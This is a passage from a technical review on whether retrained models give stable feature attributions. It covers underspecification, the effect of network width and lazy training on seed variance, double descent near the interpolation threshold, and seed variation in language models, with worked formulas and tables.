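When features are independent, models that differ in weights the training data don't determine will usually make different predictions on new inputs. But if features are correlated, the predictions may barely differ. For example, when two features are almost always equal, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes a model's predictions on the training data or on new data of the same kind.

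This can happen even when there are far more examples than weights. Take two features with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. In Advani and Saxe's solution for gradient descent, the influence of the initial value shrinks as exp(−(1 + ρ)t) for the sum of the two weights and as exp(−(1 − ρ)t) for their difference, where t is training time in suitable units. With a correlation of 0.98, the rates are 1.98 and 0.02, so the difference adjusts 99 times more slowly. When the initial sum has lost more than 99% of its influence, the initial difference still has about 95%. The data determine a unique answer, but training may stop long before reaching it.

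Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, measured this problem on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", differed in order in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among 20 small neural networks, their order differed in 40% of comparisons. The order never changed when they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, so the explainer's randomness doesn't account for the 40%.

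The seeds in the main experiments also changed the train-test split, so those rates don't measure the effect of retraining alone. Caraker and colleagues repeated the XGBoost experiment with a fixed split, varying only the random choices in training. The share of feature pairs that swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%, but the least stable pair still swapped in about half of comparisons.

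The ranking of two features is least stable when they are strongly correlated and similarly important. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Suppose one good model relies more on perimeter and another relies more on area. A single ranking of the features for both models must contradict one of them unless it ties perimeter and area. The only other way to avoid the contradiction is to use a different ranking for each model. The proof assumes that the models disagree, so it can't show how often they do in practice.

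For the neural networks, 87% of feature pairs swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Caraker and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the networks have more parameters. But they compared two kinds of model using two versions of SHAP and did not vary the size of either model, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

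### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an underdetermined system of linear equations, but the definition doesn't require the models to fit the training data exactly.

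One case from D'Amour and colleagues involves correlated features in genetics. Researchers predict traits from genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that researchers commonly keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure with different choices of representative variants. The models performed similarly on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135. These differences come from the deliberate choice of variants, not from the seed. Attributions must still differ between the models, because a variant that a model omits receives no attribution.

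Underspecification can also occur with very few parameters. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that combination. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. The first pair of values attributes the outbreak to slow transmission by people who stay infectious for a long time, and the second to fast transmission over a short period. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. A month of daily counts provides thirty data points for only two parameters, yet early in the outbreak these are hardly enough to distinguish the two explanations.

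Neural networks for images show the same thing on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The models' accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points, but they differed in how well they classified altered images. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so its ratio on ImageNet is about 0.02. The experiment measured predictions, not attributions, but it shows that a ratio far below one does not guarantee that retrained models will behave alike.

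Hinns's 2022 thesis, *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI*, proposes using explanations to measure underspecification. The method trains many models, keeps those that perform well, and calculates how much their SHAP values differ for the same inputs. It assumes that similar models get similar explanations.

The thesis illustrates the idea with eight strings of five bits. The positive examples are 01101, 11101, 11111 and 01111, and the negative ones are 00000, 00010, 10010 and 10000. A rule that checks only the second bit, only the third or only the fifth classifies all eight correctly, but each rule's explanation would credit only the bit it checks. Adding 01001 as a positive example rules out the third-bit rule, and adding 00001 as a negative one rules out the fifth-bit rule. Adding a thousand strings in which these three bits were always equal would instead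 lower the parameter-to-output ratio without ruling out any of the three rules.

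## Does a wider network learn a more repeatable function?

In many experiments, the predictions of retrained networks become more similar as width (the number of units in each hidden layer) increases, even though a wider network can represent more functions that fit its training data. The increase in similarity comes mainly from averaging across units. The main exception is due to the random function that a network computes before training.

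These results concern predictions, not attributions, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations.

### Averaging over hidden units

Suppose a network's output is the average of the contributions of H hidden units:

f(x) = (1/H) Σ cⱼ φ(aⱼ·x + bⱼ).

A network with one hidden layer can compute its output by averaging the contributions of its H hidden units. For input x, unit j contributes cⱼφ(aⱼ·x + bⱼ), where aⱼ is its vector of incoming weights, bⱼ is its bias, cⱼ is its outgoing weight, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. If the contributions are independent and each has variance v across seeds, their sum has variance Hv. Dividing the sum by H divides its variance by H², so the output has variance v/H. Going from 100 units to 10,000 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 100.

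The units are independent before training, but training makes them correlated because it adjusts them all using the same errors. If every pair of contributions has correlation r, the variance becomes v[1/H + (1 − 1/H)r]. With r = 0.01, the variance never falls below 0.01v, however wide the network is. For the variance to keep falling as 1/H, the correlation must also shrink at about that rate.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, start from a theory of infinitely wide networks in which the units behave like independent draws throughout training. They calculate that, to a first approximation, the variance of a finite network's deviations from that limit is proportional to 1/H, where H is the width. Their derivation has the rigour usual in physics but is not a formal proof. In a test with 1,000 small networks of 256 units, each trained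 on a single example, the measured variances closely matched the theory.

However, most networks don't divide the output by H. The usual initialisation gives each outgoing weight a variance proportional to 1/H, which amounts to dividing the sum by √H. The output before training then has about the same variance at every width. Whether wider networks end up more alike depends on how much of this initial randomness training removes.

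### A theorem and its conditions

Neal and colleagues, whose result for linear regression appeared above, also proved a bound for more general models with p parameters. They divide the parameter space into a small set of task directions, which matter for fitting the data, and the spare directions at right angles to them. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The parameters' positions along the spare directions have no effect on how training reduces the loss.
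- Training always reaches the same position along the task directions, whatever the initial weights.

If every parameter starts from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/p, the variance of a prediction across initial weights satisfies

Var f(x) ≤ 2cL²/p,

where c is a universal constant. L is the prediction's Lipschitz constant with respect to the parameters, meaning the most the prediction can change per unit of distance moved in parameter space. The bound falls to zero as p grows only if L grows more slowly than √p.

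Linear regression shows why this condition matters. It meets both assumptions, with L equal to the length of the input x. If the input has p features, each of size about 1, then L is about √p, so the bound stays at 2c as p grows. With n training examples, the actual variance is about 1 − n/p, which rises with p.

A standard network with one hidden layer has a similar problem. The derivative of its output with respect to the outgoing weights is the vector of hidden-unit outputs. If those outputs stay around size 1, the vector's norm grows as √H. Since p is proportional to H when the number of inputs is fixed, L grows at least as fast as √p and the condition fails. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which seed variance vanishes, but it doesn't establish that ordinary networks meet them.

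The experiments by Neal and colleagues are better evidence for ordinary networks. At each width they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, combining ten samples of training data with ten seeds. This allowed them to split the total variance of a prediction into two parts:

total variance = average over samples of the variance across seeds + variance across samples of the average over seeds.

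Variance in predictions can peak near the interpolation threshold. Once the networks were overparameterised, the variance due to seeds fell steadily with width on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The variance due to the data sample rose slowly and then levelled off, so it accounted for most of the variance in the widest networks. Total variance still fell with width, but only because the variance due to seeds shrank, so wider networks also gave more similar predictions when retrained on a new data sample.

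Neal and colleagues also trained 100 networks at each width on 80 noisy points from a sine wave, and the fitted curves were much closer together at a width of 10,000 than at 15. Total variance still fell with width when they used every training example in each step, so noise from random batches can't be causing the trend.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A wide network can fit its data with very small changes to its weights or with large ones. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights. In feature learning, the network's internal representations change substantially.

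Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, compared seed variance in both cases. They subtracted each network's initial function f₀ from its output and multiplied the result by a constant α:

F(x) = α[f(x) − f₀(x)].

When α is large, a small change in f is enough to fit the targets, so training is lazy. The weights have to move further as α shrinks, and the network then learns features. The value of α that separates the two regimes is proportional to 1/√H.

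In the main experiments, the researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They merged its ten classes into two and trained 20 networks from different initial weights for each combination of width H and α. In both lazy training and feature learning, the variance of the output across runs fell in proportion to 1/H. For this measurement they reduced the training set from 10,000 images to 1,000, because with more images the 1/H decline appears only in wider networks. The variance also did not follow this pattern at extremely small values of α, where it became very large.

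They then averaged the outputs of the 20 networks. The test error of this ensemble was almost the same at every width, although single networks improved as they got wider. Width therefore helped mainly by reducing the noise from the initial weights.

If variance is inversely proportional to width, averaging the predictions of 20 networks of width 100 gives about the same variance as one network of width 2,000. The 20 small networks have 200,000 weights in total between two neighbouring hidden layers, while the large one has 4 million. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine how repeatable the predictions are.

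### When the initial function survives

Geiger and colleagues removed the initial function, but ordinary training doesn't. In lazy training, part of it can survive at any width.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that a sufficiently wide network with the usual scaling stays close to its linear approximation during gradient descent, if the learning rate is small enough. The approximation is a linear regression in which the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. As in ordinary linear regression, training changes only what the training examples determine. For an infinitely wide network with one output, trained to convergence on squared loss, the result is

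f(x) = g(x) + Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹(Y − g(X)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a new input, X is the list of n training inputs and Y is the list of their targets.
- g is the function the network computes before training, and g(X) is the list of its values at the training inputs.
- Θ(x,x′) is the neural tangent kernel. To calculate it, one multiplies the derivative of the output at x with respect to each parameter by the same derivative at x′, then adds the products. It indicates how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x.
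- Θ(x,X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and Θ(X,X) is the n × n matrix of values between training inputs.

At infinite width, Θ is the same for every seed and stays constant during training, so g is the only random part. If q(x) stands for Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹, the formula can be rearranged as

f(x) = q(x)Y + [g(x) − q(x)g(X)].

The term q(x)Y doesn't depend on the seed. The bracket is what remains of the initial function after training has corrected it at the training inputs and spread those corrections to x. It is zero at the training inputs themselves, so every retrain fits the data exactly, but it is generally not zero elsewhere. If C(x,x′) is the covariance of g(x) and g(x′) across seeds, the variance of the trained prediction is

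Var f(x) = C(x,x) − 2q(x)C(X,x) + q(x)C(X,X)q(x)ᵀ.

This variance is the limit as width goes to infinity, so widening the network further can't remove it.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, trained on a single example, the variance is easy to calculate. If all inputs have the same length, it depends only on the angle θ between the new input and the training input. The correlation between the initial outputs at the two inputs is ρ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π, and q = ½[ρ + (1 − θ/π) cos θ]. The share of the initial variance that survives is 1 − 2qρ + q²:

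| Angle from the training input | ρ | q | Share of initial variance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 | 92% |

This network has an infinite parameter-to-output ratio, yet retrained copies of it give different outputs for any input that differs in direction from the training example. Adding training examples usually reduces these differences, because a new input is then more likely to resemble a training example.

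The surviving variance disappears if g is zero, which researchers can arrange by subtracting the initial function or using the antisymmetrical initialisation of Zhang and colleagues. It also disappears if g shrinks as the network gets wider. Dividing the output by H instead of √H makes g shrink this way, but the network then learns features and the formula no longer applies.

At finite width, the kernel also varies between seeds. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance of lazily trained networks by source. The part due only to the initial function approaches the infinite-width value above, while the parts involving random variation in the kernel fall as 1/H. They derived these rates for one hidden layer and argued informally that they extend to deeper networks. Experiments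 with ensembles of 100 deeper networks, trained on subsets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, showed the same rates.

This split explains why seed variance can fall as 1/H in the lazy networks of Geiger and colleagues but doesn't vanish in the standard infinite-width limit. They removed the initial function, so only the variation in the kernel remained.

Neal and colleagues did not remove the initial function, but it was probably small in their networks. They used PyTorch's default initialisation, which with ReLU units gives the initial output a variance of only about one eighteenth of the mean squared input. Seed variance could therefore fall a long way before it got close to any remaining floor.

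### Comparing networks at the same stage of training

Networks of different widths learn at different speeds, which can reverse the apparent effect of width. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each width on CIFAR-10, using a scaling that allows feature learning. The wider networks' class scores varied more across seeds after equal training time, but consistently less at equal ensemble training accuracy.

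The wide networks varied more at equal times because they had learned more. With this scaling, outputs start near zero, so networks that have barely begun to learn agree because their outputs are all still small. In the theory, the variance of a prediction on new data grows during training and doesn't return to zero when the network fits its training data. Researchers who train every size for the same number of passes through the data may therefore be comparing an early stage of a narrow network with a late stage of a wide one.

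The amount of training data also matters. In a simplified linear network with one hidden layer, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the total variance of the training predictions during learning grew roughly as n/H, where n is the number of examples and H is the network's width, when they added examples without increasing the total size of the targets. Making the network ten times wider and the dataset ten times larger would leave this estimate unchanged. The approximation fails when the number of examples is close to the width, so it can't give precise predictions for most practical networks. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance in this model and in 64-channel networks trained on CIFAR-10.

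### How closely different widths agree

If wide networks approach a single limiting function, networks of different widths should also agree. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this on images and text in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They used maximal update parameterisation, a way of scaling initial weights and learning rates so that wide networks still learn features. In most experiments they trained the networks on each example only once.

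For each test input, they compared the score that a network gave the correct answer with the score from the widest network. The typical difference shrank steadily as width increased. The width needed for training curves to be nearly indistinguishable depended on the task:

| Task | Width needed | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | about 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images |
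| Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles | about 4,000 | one pass |

These comparisons also limit how far apart the scores of retrained networks can be. If two networks' scores are each within a distance d of the widest network's, they must be within 2d of each other. But the measure covers only the score for the correct answer, so the networks could still score the alternatives differently.

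On the harder tasks, ImageNet and text, the agreement weakened as training went on, starting with the narrowest networks. It also weakened when Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same images. When they trained on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, differences between widths persisted on the training set, although both the seed variance and the remaining error of ensembles approached zero on test images. The differences were much larger when they mislabelled half the images in a set of 50,000, and some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

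In single-pass training, ensembles of narrow networks performed worse than one wide network. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same ensemble error at every width, but they trained their networks until they had fitted a small training set. In single-pass training, a narrow network may have learned less than a wide one by the time the data run out. Averaging removes the disagreement between narrow networks but not the errors they share. Narrow networks trained from different seeds can therefore learn nearly the same function, even though a wider network would learn a different one.

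### Depth

Adding layers increases the number of parameters but doesn't have the same effect as adding units to each layer. Neal and colleagues note that variance followed a different trend when they varied depth rather than width. When Geiger and colleagues compared networks with three and nine hidden layers, the extra layers hardly affected the ensembles' test error but made individual networks worse. They interpret this as a sign that depth increases the variation caused by initial weights.

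Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory suggests that random variation accumulates through a network, because each layer's representations pass their variation to the next layer, which adds more. In a linear network of depth four, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, although it reduced the final variance of the tangent kernel relative to its mean. A deep, narrow network may therefore differ in repeatability from a shallow, wide one with the same parameter-to-output ratio.

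### Transformers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten language-model training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their initial weights and in the composition of their training batches. The larger models are deeper as well as wider, so these runs can't isolate the effect of width.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means the models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Average accuracy was much more consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, in which the training loss had suddenly spiked.

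Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions that these models assign to the next token. They used five seeds per size and measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the models give token s probabilities P(s) and Q(s), the divergence is

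Σ P(s) log[P(s)/Q(s)].

The models became more alike in the first 256 training steps, while they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though their prediction loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training. Untrained models are fairly similar because they give every token roughly the same probability. The models agreed more on common tokens and grammatical words than on rare tokens, nouns and verbs.

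One of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, seed 3, is one of two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that these two runs are much further from the other seeds than those seeds are from one another. Seed 3 appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so it probably makes the largest models look less repeatable than they usually are. The larger models still converged more strongly, which makes that result more convincing.

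But these models were not overparameterised by the simple count. They trained on about 300 billion tokens, so counting one output per token gives a ratio of parameters to outputs of about 0.00005 for the smallest model and 0.0014 for the largest. The results suggest that larger transformers make more repeatable predictions even when this ratio is well below one, but they don't show what happens above one.

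*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) includes a case closer to the threshold, a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, or 1.5 parameters per token. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the differences between them are not reliable, but either source alone seems enough to produce most of the variation. The experiment covers one model size, so it can't show a trend with size.

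Models with similar loss or accuracy can also disagree about individual inputs. Two classifiers that are both 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of inputs if they err on different inputs. Stable performance is therefore weak evidence that retrained models compute the same function. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that the performance of transformers trained on chemical structures varied by only about 1% across seeds, much less than across model sizes, but this doesn't measure how often two runs differed on the same molecule.

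Even performance isn't always stable in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

Architecture may matter as much as size. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) measured how much averaging predictions across seeds improved test loss, which indicates how much the predictions varied. The average gain was 0.001003 for standard transformers and 0.000018 for a generalised linear model, a simple form of regression. These models differ in far more than parameter count. A regression of this kind usually has a single best solution, so its predictions vary little between seeds.

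## What happens when a model is only just large enough to fit its training data?

A model near the interpolation threshold can be much less repeatable than a smaller or a larger one. If its training targets contain errors, it has just enough parameters to fit them, usually only by giving some weights extreme values. Its error on new data often peaks there too. As models grow, this error can fall, rise to the peak and then fall again, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named double descent.

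### Label noise in linear regression

Linear regression shows this peak directly in the attributions, because the weights are the input gradient. Suppose n training examples have p independent features, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Each target is a fixed linear function of the features plus random noise of variance 1, which stands for errors in the labels. Below the threshold, least squares has a single solution. Above it, training from zero weights reaches the shortest exact fit. If someone retrains with fresh noise in the targets, the expected total variance of the weights is

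p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold, and n/(p − n − 1) above it.

These formulas follow from standard results on random matrices. The expected variance is infinite when p is within one of n. For 100 examples:

| Weights p | Ratio p/n | Variance from label noise | Variance from initial weights (s² = 1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
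| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The last column repeats the earlier result for random initial weights, 1 − n/p. Above the threshold, it rises with model size while the third column falls, so whether a larger model looks more or less stable depends on what changes between runs. A lender who retrains on newly collected labels gets the variance in the third column. If a researcher changes only the seed, every run fits the same label errors in the same way, so the variance is the one in the last column.

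As with random initial weights, a small variance doesn't guarantee similar attributions. If the true weights have length 1 and only the noise changes, the typical cosine between two runs is about 0.50 with 50 weights, 0.08 with 110 and 0.47 with 1,000. If the inputs also change, the cosine with 1,000 weights is only 0.05, because each sample of 100 examples covers a different small part of the 1,000-dimensional input space.

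### Why nearly redundant examples amplify noise

Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training examples, (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). If the true weights are (1, 1), the targets are 2 and 2.1. If someone records the second target as 2.2 by mistake, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.1w₂ = 0.2, so w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 0. An error of 0.1 in one target has moved each weight by 1, and the first feature now appears to have no effect. The examples differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so w₂ has to change by ten times the error to fit it.

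Adding a third feature makes the error easier to fit. If that feature is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, the shortest exact fit gives it a weight of about 0.1 and moves the other two weights by only 0.005. Keeping two features and adding a third example also helps. If that example is (1, 2) and its target is correct, least squares no longer has to fit the error exactly, and neither weight moves by more than 0.1.

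For larger datasets, the singular values of X measure how much the examples vary in each independent direction. Noise in a direction with singular value d adds 1/d² to the total weight variance. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the singular values lie between about 22 and 42. With only 100 features, the smallest is typically around 0.1, so noise in that one direction adds about 100 to the variance.

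*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar explanation for neural networks, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The Hessian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue approaches zero at the threshold. Duplicate examples or redundant parameters can move the threshold away from p = nK.

### Agreement between retrained networks

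In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how well retrained networks agree on either side of the threshold. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying a width parameter k from 1 to 64. This parameter sets the number of filters, the convolutional equivalent of hidden units. One set of networks was trained on clean labels and the other on labels of which 20% were wrong, with the same errors in every run. Training lasted 4,000 passes through the data.

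To compare two networks, they picked three images at random and took the plane through them in pixel space. They recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on that plane and calculated the share of points where the classes matched, averaged over 500 such planes.

With noisy labels, very narrow and very wide networks agreed well across different initial weights, but agreement dropped sharply near width k = 10, where test error also peaked. The number of parameters grows roughly as k², so the parameter-to-output ratio is about 0.5 at k = 10 and about 22 at the standard width of 64. With clean labels, agreement still dipped slightly, although test error had no second peak. Narrow networks may agree partly because they cannot fit the wrong labels, and at k = 4 they fitted few of them.

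In linear regression, changing only the initial weights would not produce this dip. Networks probably differ because their initial weights also affect which hidden features they learn. Each run then has a different set of nearly redundant features, so the same label errors distort its predictions differently. Somepalli and colleagues found a similar dip when they fixed the initial weights and varied the data, though they describe this variation as random sampling in the main text and as a change in data order in the appendix.

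The networks near k = 10 also divided the planes into many small regions of different classes. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) confirmed this peak in fragmentation with 10% label noise. At k = 10, wrongly labelled images sat just inside a region of their assigned class, while at k = 64 they sat near the middle of a larger one. The wide networks made fewer errors on test images even though these regions were larger. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the extra error at the threshold comes from unstable boundaries that the network doesn't need in order to fit the data.

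Unlike in linear regression, the peak was not exactly at the point of perfect fit. With noisy labels, the networks at k = 10 still did not fit some of the mislabelled training images. Disagreement also depends on training time. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) reports that, across 20 copies of the smaller ResNet-10 trained with 20% label noise, the disagreement between decision boundaries rose as the networks fitted the wrong labels, then fell as training continued.

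These experiments compare predicted classes rather than attributions. In a separate test with clean labels and ordinary training, standard ResNet-18s agreed at 83.7% of the points on the planes. Their test accuracy was 95.3%, so two of them would agree on at least about 90.6% of test images. Their predictions were less stable between images than on real images, which matters for Integrated Gradients and SHAP because both evaluate the network on artificial inputs.

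### Variance can peak without an exact fit

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how much predictions change when the training data change. They split CIFAR-10's training images in half, trained a ResNet-34 on each half, and repeated this with three random splits at every width. As width increased, the variance of the predictions rose to a peak and then fell, while the bias fell steadily. They found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and loss functions.

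The relative size of the bias and the variance determines whether test error shows a double descent. In the main experiment, the bias was much larger than the variance, so total error fell steadily and hid the peak in variance. Adding label noise raised the variance enough to make the peak visible in the error. A smooth error curve therefore doesn't show that retrained models agree equally well at every size.

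Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which the peak has nothing to do with interpolation. It has d inputs and p linear hidden units with random incoming weights that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the outgoing weights, using far more examples than there are inputs or hidden units, and the targets contain no noise. With very weak regularisation, the variance of the predictions relative to that of the targets is

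γ(1 − γ), where γ = p/d,

for γ up to 1, and zero beyond that. The variance is largest when there are half as many hidden units as inputs.

Because this network is linear, the same formula gives the attribution variance as a share of the true weights' squared length. The hidden units confine the attribution to p random directions out of d, and training finds the closest match to the true weights within them. The typical cosine between two runs is therefore γ. With 1,000 inputs, increasing the hidden units from 100 to 500 to 900 takes the attribution variance from 0.09 to 0.25 and back to 0.09, while the cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. Here the attributions become more similar throughout, even while their variance is rising, because the signal grows faster than the noise.

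### How sharply the loss changes around training images

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) studied a quantity closer to an attribution, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input pixels. They trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, leaving out weight decay, data augmentation and batch normalisation, which could have obscured the effect of size. The average length of the gradient at the training images peaked at the interpolation threshold, at a width of 15, and then fell rapidly. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, and in ResNet-18s with a more usual training set-up, where the threshold was at a width of 18.

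This suggests that networks well past the threshold respond more smoothly to small changes in the input, but it doesn't establish that their input gradients are smaller or more repeatable. An input-gradient attribution uses the class score, not the loss. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is, apart from its sign,

(1 − P) × the gradient of the score margin,

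where P is the probability of the labelled class and the margin is that class's score minus the other's. If P rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the first factor falls by a factor of 100. The loss gradient would then shrink tenfold even if the gradient of the margin grew tenfold. Larger networks fit their training images with more confidence, so some of the decline may reflect this. The measurement also concerns the length of the gradient in each network, and two short gradients can point in completely different directions.

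A network can also be smooth without having learned anything true about the images. When Gamba and colleagues trained ResNets on entirely random labels, the loss still became smoother around the training images beyond the threshold, while test accuracy stayed close to chance.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation can remove the peak by preventing extreme weights. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the sum of squared errors. In a direction with singular value d, the variance caused by label noise then changes from 1/d² to d²/(d² + λ)². With λ = 1, a direction with a singular value of 0.1 contributes about 0.01 instead of 100. The drawback is a bias towards small weights.

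Early stopping has a similar effect on noise, since gradient descent fits the directions with small singular values last. Ridge regression also removes variance between seeds, because it has a single solution that fully trained runs reach from any initial weights. Early stopping, however, preserves more of the initial weights, so it can make runs with different seeds less alike while making them less sensitive to label noise.

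*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that double descent is an edge case with little practical relevance, because practitioners routinely use early stopping and other regularisation. It suggests this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't find double descent. Another plausible reason, for language models, is that they are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. However, the paper's argument is about test error, and Yang and colleagues' networks had a peak in variance even though they were trained with weight decay, the same kind of penalty that ridge regression uses.

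### Does the parameter count measure complexity?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that plots of double descent combine two different ways of adding parameters. In their experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree and then, once it couldn't usefully grow further, averaged more trees. Adding leaves helps the model fit the training data, while averaging trees reduces variance. The second descent begins exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

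The switch is less obvious in linear regression. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a weight that the data can determine. Curth and colleagues show that beyond this point, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm is equivalent to finding n main directions in the inputs, without using the targets, and then fitting n weights to them. Further features improve those directions but don't add fitted weights. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, remove it or create several by choosing when to switch between the two kinds of growth.

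Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. The methods they study predict a weighted sum of the training targets. To calculate the measure, they add up the squared coefficients in that sum for each new input, average the totals over those inputs, and multiply by n. For the regression in the table above, this equals n times the variance from label noise. A model with 110 weights therefore has about 1,100 effective parameters on average, and a model with 1,000 weights has about 11. The test errors for trees, boosting and linear regression form ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against this measure. They did not test neural networks.

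If this criticism is right, a parameter-to-output ratio near one doesn't by itself predict unstable attributions, because the effect depends on how the model reached that size. But plotting the results against a different horizontal axis doesn't make two retrained models agree, and the regression with 110 weights still has a weight variance of 11.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) also rejects the raw parameter count as a guide to complexity, but treats double descent as a real effect that even linear models show. Wilson argues that a large model can represent many solutions and still tend to learn simple ones.

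Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reply to Curth and colleagues more directly. They argue that the effective parameter count rules out double descent by construction, because it implicitly depends on the error it is supposed to explain. Their alternative measures how different a model's features are for different inputs:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(φ(x), φ(x′)),

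where φ(x) is the model's feature vector for input x. For a neural network, φ(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter, and the measure is averaged over training. With this measure on the horizontal axis, double descent remained for random forests and for regression on fixed random features. It disappeared for neural networks and gradient boosting, because the largest models were less complex than some smaller ones.

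Allerbo and Schön also found a problem with Belkin and colleagues' neural network experiment on handwritten digits. Networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of the next smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the initialisation changed, so it may be an artefact of the procedure. But when Allerbo and Schön trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random initialisation at every size, test error still showed double descent as the number of hidden units grew.

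## If two networks predict alike, must their attributions agree?

Similar predictions don't guarantee similar attributions. An attribution depends on how a model's output changes when its input changes, and two functions can have almost equal values everywhere but very different slopes. Shapley values are safer than gradients because they compare outputs at separate inputs, but two models' Shapley values are only sure to agree if the models also agree on inputs that may never occur in practice.

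### One small change, explained three ways

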